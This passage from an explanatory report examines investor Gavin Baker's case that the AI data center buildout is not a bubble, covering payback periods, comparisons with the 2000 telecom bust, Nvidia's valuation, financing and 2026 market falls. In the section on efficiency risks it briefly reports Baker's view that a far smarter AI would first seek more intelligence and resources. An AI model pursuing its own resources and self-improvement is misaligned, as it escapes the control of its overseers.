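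High rents and long chip lives aren't independent evidence, either. Customers rent six-year-old chips partly because they can't get enough new ones. If the shortage ended, rents would fall and owners would retire old chips sooner. In the table, a data center that seemed set to earn 31% a year over ten years could end up losing 10% a year over three years.

### Can a data center pay for itself in ten months?

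In late August 2026, Baker told a16z that new data centers could pay for themselves in nine or ten months, citing figures from Nebius and CoreWeave. He said he had rarely seen companies invest tens of billions of dollars and recover the money in under a year. According to 龙, he reasoned that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, that customers prepay 50–60% of it ($25–30 billion), and that the rest would go to the spot market and earn back its cost even faster.

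The prepayments Nebius has received aren't profit yet, because it still owes those customers computing time and has to spend money on electricity and staff to provide it. In the spring of 2026, it had $4.8 billion of deferred revenue, which is money received for services not yet provided, and expected to recognize it as revenue over one to five years, 24/7 Wall St. reports.

In the earlier example, the data center earns $25 billion a year and costs $5 billion a year to run, so the owner recovers the $50 billion in two and a half years. If customers pay $27.5 billion on the first day for their first 13 months of service, the owner receives nothing more until those months are over and still needs two and a half years to recover the cost. If the owner instead credits that prepayment evenly over a three-year contract, the payback period falls to about 25 months, but customers' later payments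 are smaller.

The other half of Baker's reasoning has a different problem. Nebius's management said that upfront payments covered 50–60% of the capex for those particular deals. To collect $25–30 billion for a gigawatt on these terms, the owner would have to sell all of it to customers who prepay, leaving nothing to rent out at spot prices.

Nebius expects new deals to pay back in one year and ten months, down from two to three years in the past, according to Rivkin's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)*. That is more than twice as long as Baker's figure, but still very good, because if the chips last six years, the owner has more than four years left to make a profit. However, only about 70% of the quarter's new deals included prepayments, and new capacity doesn't earn money right away. Andrey Korolenko, Nebius's infrastructure chief, said the company first has to commission the data center, build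 the network and chip clusters, and bring customers on board, according to Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom*. Quartr's *Nebius (NBIS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* reports that Nebius lost $190.4 million in the second quarter.

Baker added that owners can borrow cheaply against GPUs, so shareholders might recover their own money in much less than a year. Borrowing speeds this up because shareholders put in less, but the data center's owner then owes money to lenders as well as computing time to customers.

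### What could cut demand

Baker has named several developments that would undermine his case. In December 2025, AI on phones scared him most, according to tmfnk's *Invest like the best*. If a phone can run a model that is good enough for most purposes, its owner has little reason to pay for answers from a data center.

Baker seemed less worried by May 2026. He thought people would use as much computing as they could get, and he was surprised that nearly all the revenue from AI models went to the most capable ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had amazed him when it came out, but a few months later he found it "intolerable". If other users' standards rise as quickly, models that run on phones will always be about as good as what users found acceptable a year earlier, though that may be enough for simple questions.

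An end to scaling gains would be more serious. Developers have found that models improve predictably when they train them with more computing power and data, and much of the spending is based on the assumption that this will continue. Baker pointed out in December that nobody knows why this happens. He compared AI researchers to the ancient Egyptians, who measured the sun's movements precisely without understanding orbits. Versolexis reports that he also thought AI would have made no progress between mid-2024 and late 2025, during a long wait for better chips, without the new technique of reasoning. Reasoning models use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer.

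The third danger is that AI makes itself much more efficient. Baker usually relies on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power eventually beat clever human design. Investors panicked in March 2026 over TurboQuant, a Google technique for saving memory, but Baker couldn't find a single AI engineer who expected it to reduce demand for memory chips. Still, he wasn't sure that the lesson would hold for AI systems far more intelligent than people. He said in May that such a system would probably first want to be smarter and have more resources, and that it would get there by making itself more efficient, which he called "an actual risk".

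Greater efficiency wouldn't necessarily reduce spending, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. If a new method cut the computing needed for each task by 90%, customers would have to do ten times as many tasks to keep the same data centers busy. That is possible, since Baker said that token use at Atreides grew a hundredfold between March and August 2026. But a software improvement can spread in weeks, while companies may need years to find enough new work for AI. Rents could fall sharply in the meantime, and owners counting on spot prices or on contracts about to expire would have the most to lose.

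## How does the AI buildout compare with the telecom bubble of 2000?

Unlike in the telecom bubble, customers are using nearly all the available computing capacity, and the largest builders are very profitable companies that have paid for most of the AI buildout themselves. Both differences make a collapse like that of 2001 and 2002 less likely. But heavy use today is weak evidence about demand in 2028, and the companies' spare cash shrank quickly in 2026.

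### What went wrong in telecom

After Congress opened American telecom markets to more competition in 1996, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable across the country. Many believed a claim, spread by WorldCom and others, that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling roughly once a year. Over two years, the first rate would multiply traffic by 256 and the second by four.

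New equipment also let each strand of fiber carry far more data, so the same traffic needed less cable. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and companies that had borrowed in the expectation of the old prices couldn't repay their lenders. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud, filed that July.

### Dark fiber and busy chips

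Fiber is "dark" until someone attaches the optical equipment it needs to carry traffic. Baker told a16z in October 2025 that 97% of the fiber in America was dark at the peak of the bubble, but "there are no dark GPUs". In May 2026 he put unused fiber at 99% and said every GPU was running at 100% utilization, according to The Transcript Desk.

The 97% figure for unused fiber is sound, though it describes the bust better than the peak. In September 2002, the Wall Street Journal reported an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that 2.7% of installed fiber was in use. The 99% figure, probably a slip, would mean that less than half as much fiber was in use.

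Neither figure measures how much money the telecom companies wasted, because digging the trench is the expensive part of laying cable, and builders deliberately put in many more strands than they needed at first. Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data center, so nobody buys thousands of spares. Leaving 20% of GPUs idle would be much worse than leaving 20% of fiber unused. The loss would also be harder to recover, because fiber from 1999 could still carry video in 2010, when a chip of the same age was obsolete.

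Baker's contrast also doesn't distinguish between installing a chip, renting it out, keeping it busy and making a profit on it. Some GPUs were dark when he spoke. Within days of the a16z interview's publication, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said on *BG2* that he had "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", because Microsoft didn't have enough finished buildings with power. This was the reverse of the telecom problem, since the customers were waiting for the equipment.

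Baker told doubters to read any technical paper on training, where he said the biggest problem is that GPUs are "melting from overuse". Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) partly supports him. When Meta trained its model on about 16,000 GPUs, faulty GPUs were the most common cause of unexpected interruptions. But the chips did only about 40% of their theoretical maximum calculations, which is normal in training, because they spent much of their time waiting for data. So "100% utilization" can only mean that chips are switched on and assigned to someone.

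GPUs may be busy even when revenue from AI customers doesn't cover the cost of the chips, because AI developers can also rent them with investors' money.

Baker is still right on the main point, that customers want the capacity. After the big cloud companies reported results in summer 2026, the asset manager Janus Henderson (2026) noted that their revenue growth was accelerating and was limited mainly by computing capacity rather than customer demand.

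### Why a shortage can turn into a glut

Suppose data centers can supply 100 units of computing and customers want 130. Every chip is in use and rents are rising. Builders expect demand to double by the time new data centers open, so they order enough to bring supply to 260. If demand grows by only 50%, to 195, a quarter of the capacity will sit idle, even though every chip was in use until the new data centers opened.

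Shortages also make demand look larger than it is, because customers order more than they need when they fear they won't get enough. This happened to Cisco, which struggled in 2000 to get parts fast enough to fill its orders. In the spring of 2001, after many of those orders had vanished, it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

Baker thinks customers are less likely to abandon their contracts now than in the telecom bubble. In August 2026 he considered what would happen if a hyperscaler broke a long-term contract for memory chips because supply had become plentiful. The supplier could give the hyperscaler's share to a competitor, and the hyperscaler would be last in line in the next shortage, according to 龙. That gives a company with money a good reason to honor its contracts, but it wouldn't have saved the suppliers of Global Crossing, which had no money. Honoring contracts could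 also make a glut worse, because customers would keep accepting chips they no longer needed.

There has been one sign of slower growth. In October 2026, data from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, showed spending on AI tokens leveling out (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026, *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders*). The data covers only Ramp's customers, and GPU rents rose in the same month, so it may not mean much yet.

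### Is Nvidia cheap?

Baker's figure for Cisco, 150 or 180 times earnings, is about right. At its peak in March 2000, Cisco was worth roughly $550 billion. It earned $2.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended that July, or $3.9 billion before certain charges, mostly for acquisitions. Its shares therefore traded at about 200 times earnings, or 140 times earnings before those charges.

Nvidia traded at a far lower multiple in October 2025, 40 times earnings. Baker said that by August 2026 the shares had reached their lowest price in ten years relative to the profit analysts expected. (The summary above 龙's transcript says two years.) The two valuations aren't directly comparable, because the 40 was based on profit Nvidia had already made.

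A low multiple can also be a warning, because investors pay little for a dollar of profit when they expect profits to fall. This is why memory chip makers often look cheapest just before a slump. In mid-2018, Micron's shares cost about five times its yearly earnings, and the next year its profit fell by more than half. Baker said investors were treating Nvidia this way because they were certain that forecasts of its earnings were far too high, but that he couldn't find any data in Silicon Valley to support that belief.

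Cisco's shareholders lost money because they had paid a very high price for each dollar of profit, and then the profit disappeared, with Cisco reporting a loss for fiscal 2001. Nvidia's lower price-to-earnings multiple protects its shareholders from paying such a high price for current profit, but not from a collapse in that profit.

### Who is paying for the data centers

Baker said in May 2026 that the AI buildout was "still overwhelmingly funded out of operating cash flows", and that crashes are particularly severe when debt has funded the construction. One reason is that a company that buys a bankrupt rival's equipment cheaply can undercut its competitors, which helped push down prices in telecom.

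Baker's claim was still narrowly true for the four hyperscalers together in the autumn, when their operating cash flow over the previous twelve months exceeded their capex by $62 billion. David George, who interviewed Baker in October 2025, described an "$800 billion buffer, growing $300 billion every year", consisting of about $500 billion in cash plus a year's free cash flow. George may have been counting more than four companies, but that growth has mostly disappeared. Interactive Brokers, which counts five hyperscalers, also found they were spending virtually all their operating cash flow on capex.

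Some of their obligations are backstops, or promises to step in if another company can't pay, rather than ordinary debt. Alphabet's July filing included about $51 billion for backstopping other companies' data centers, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet had just reported the first negative free cash flow in its history, and its shares fell by nearly 7%, even though its cloud business had grown by 82%.

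Baker responds that the companies will generate more cash. According to 龙, if operating cash flow reached Baker's August estimate of about $2 trillion, instead of the expected $1.3–1.4 trillion, the companies would borrow about $700 billion less and might be able to pay for the next few years of construction themselves.

The $700 billion is the difference between the two cash flow figures. For all of it to replace borrowing, the companies would have to be planning to spend about $2 trillion over the same period. 龙's article gives no year for these figures, but Fitzgerald expects the four hyperscalers to spend about half that in 2027. The companies might also use the extra cash to build more instead of borrowing less, which is quite likely if Baker is right that they are terrified of falling behind.

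Lenders were becoming more nervous. Baker noted in August that the cost of insuring each big technology company's debt against default had risen. According to 龙, he said some private investors saw this as banks routinely hedging their own commitments. That may be right, but it would also mean the banks had committed enough money to want protection.

Neoclouds resemble the telecom companies of 2000 more closely. CoreWeave borrowed heavily to build quickly, and by October rising interest rates were hurting neoclouds badly, according to Weber and colleagues. Baker said in August that many of them had to sign long contracts with customers before lenders would finance their GPUs. Those contracts protect a neocloud if rents fall, but they stop it from charging today's higher rents when it needs to refinance its loans at higher rates.

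### Nvidia's deals with its customers

In circular financing, or round-tripping, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales although no outside money has come in.

Telecom suppliers did something similar with loans. Lucent, which made network equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecom company that bought Lucent's products. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent.

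Baker accepted in October 2025 that round-tripping was "objectively happening, although at small scale". He attributed it to competition from Google, which he considered Nvidia's most dangerous rival because it makes its own AI chip, the TPU. If Google offers an AI developer like Anthropic chips and help with raising money, he argued, Nvidia can hardly avoid making similar offers to others. In November 2026, according to 金融界, he gave a related reason for Nvidia's support of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Between 2012 and 2022, he said, makers of data center chips had only four or five large buyers, who could push prices down, and Nvidia doesn't want a few AI companies to gain the same power.

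This explanation is plausible, but a good motive doesn't make the investments safer. Lucent was also competing for customers. The investments' safety depends on whether the developers eventually earn enough from their own customers to pay for the chips. On that question, Anthropic's rapid growth supports Baker's case more than his point about Google does.

Nvidia's exposure has also grown more complicated. By August 2026 it had invested in almost every major AI developer, and it was helping GPU buyers get credit in exchange for a share of their revenue when GPU rental prices rose above a set level. Baker thought investors misunderstood this arrangement, which he said could quickly give Nvidia the equivalent of a large cloud business that collects royalties. Nvidia would do very well while rental prices stayed high, but if they collapsed, the royalties would stop just as its chip sales fell,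 and it might have to cover some of its customers' loans.

### Could shortages prevent a bubble?

Baker concedes that historical precedent counts against his view. "We should expect a bubble. And that's terrifying," he said in May 2026, citing the economist Carlota Perez. Canals and railroads both had bubbles, and Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes how investors pour money into each major new technology, build too much, and suffer a crash before the technology spreads through the economy.

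Baker was thinking partly of how a bubble drives out investors who resist it. George Vanderheiden, a Fidelity fund manager, stayed out of technology shares in 1999 and put most of his fund into tobacco companies and homebuilders. His clients lost patience, and he retired in early 2000, just before technology shares crashed. As skeptics like him leave, the remaining investors increasingly agree with one another. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls this a breakdown in diversity, and Baker said he was "beginning to worry a little bit" about one in AI.

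Baker's main hope was that a limited supply of chips would keep the industry from building too much. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips and has expanded more slowly than Huang wanted. Baker guessed that with unlimited supply Nvidia could sell $2 trillion, perhaps even $3 trillion, of GPUs in 2026 or 2027, and that at some point this would be too many. He said that if no bubble came, TSMC would have "single-handedly prevented" it.

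He also explained how this could fail. Intel and Samsung are perhaps nine to fifteen months behind TSMC, and customers who can't get enough chips have started going to them. If either company expands aggressively, TSMC may have to do the same to protect its position. SpaceX is also planning an enormous chip factory, the Terafab, with help from Intel. Baker said TSMC's decisions about capacity were the one thing he would watch to tell whether a bubble was forming.

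Electricity is a weaker limit, since Baker expected the shortage to start easing in 2027 or 2028 as manufacturers made more turbines. A shortage of chips or power also can't stop investors from overpaying for shares or lenders from making bad loans. It may even encourage them, because scarcity raises the profits on existing capacity.

Political opposition may last longer. In August Baker called regulation the biggest of the unlikely but severe risks to his case, and said a moratorium on data centers in New York had unsettled him. He blamed the industry for poor public relations. He said that people wrongly believed data centers raise their electricity bills, and that under current agreements the neighbors' bills usually fall.

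By late August Baker was more worried about building too little than too much. If demand grew quickly and supply didn't, the price of using AI could rise sharply instead of falling. He repeated a suggestion by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, that tokens might become ten times as expensive, though he admitted it sounded absurd. According to 龙, George added that only large companies and rich people might then be able to afford enough computing power.

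In November Baker was again glad of the shortages. He said that if interest rates had been zero and electricity plentiful, TSMC and the memory makers might have expanded their capacity by 300% or 400%, which would have been much more dangerous. His two views of the shortages are compatible, because a shortage can be bad for people who use AI and good for people who own data centers. He hoped for a slower investment cycle lasting decades, like the building of the railroads. But that is an odd comparison to find comforting, because six months earlier Baker had named railroads as an example of a bubble.

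### The market falls of 2026

Many AI shares lost 40% to 60% in July 2026, by Baker's count. On *Invest Like the Best* in August, he described the month as all of 2022, a terrible year for technology shares, squeezed into one month. One cause he gave, 龙 reports, was Meta's announcement that it would rent out some of its computing power, which led investors to conclude that it had too much. Baker pointed out that Meta hadn't cut its capex plans, and its later forecasts support him.

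Investors also worried about Kimi K3 and other open models, which were taking business from more expensive ones. Baker replied that a token takes the same amount of computing whoever made the model, so cheap models move profit from AI developers to the owners of data centers without reducing the need for chips. The amount of computing is the same for models of the same size and design, but a smaller or more efficient model needs less per token, and demand for chips then depends on how many more tokens people use.

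Baker spent weeks in Silicon Valley asking people for any metric that was getting worse. He said he found none, apart from disputed outside data on Anthropic's growth. Baker and George's *Is AI a Bubble?* (2026), which a16z posted on July 14, is a replay of their October 2025 conversation, so it adds no new evidence.

Strong business figures after a fall in share prices offer only limited reassurance. Cisco's sales were still up 66% on the previous year in the quarter that ended in October 2000, seven months after its shares peaked. The people Baker asked could tell him about current orders, but investors in July were worried about future orders. So far, events have favored Baker's view, as GPU rental prices kept rising and Nvidia's shares reached a record in October.

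Nvidia's shares had already fallen from that record when Huang's resignation became public on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Dan Ives’ Top 10 AI Revolution Stock Picks* (2026) mentions a wider technology rout on November 5. The shares fell by about 14% on the day of the announcement before recovering somewhat, Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test*.

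Baker said on November 17 that the fall in Nvidia's shares reflected investors' judgment of the company without Huang. He thought Huang would be harder to replace than Steve Jobs was at Apple, because Nvidia's biggest customers are developing their own chips and its supplier relationships depend on him personally. The timing supports this explanation. Over the five trading days to November 13, Nvidia lost 12.75% while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). If investors had mainly been losing faith in AI spending, the Nasdaq, which includes many companies that depend on it, would probably have fallen too.
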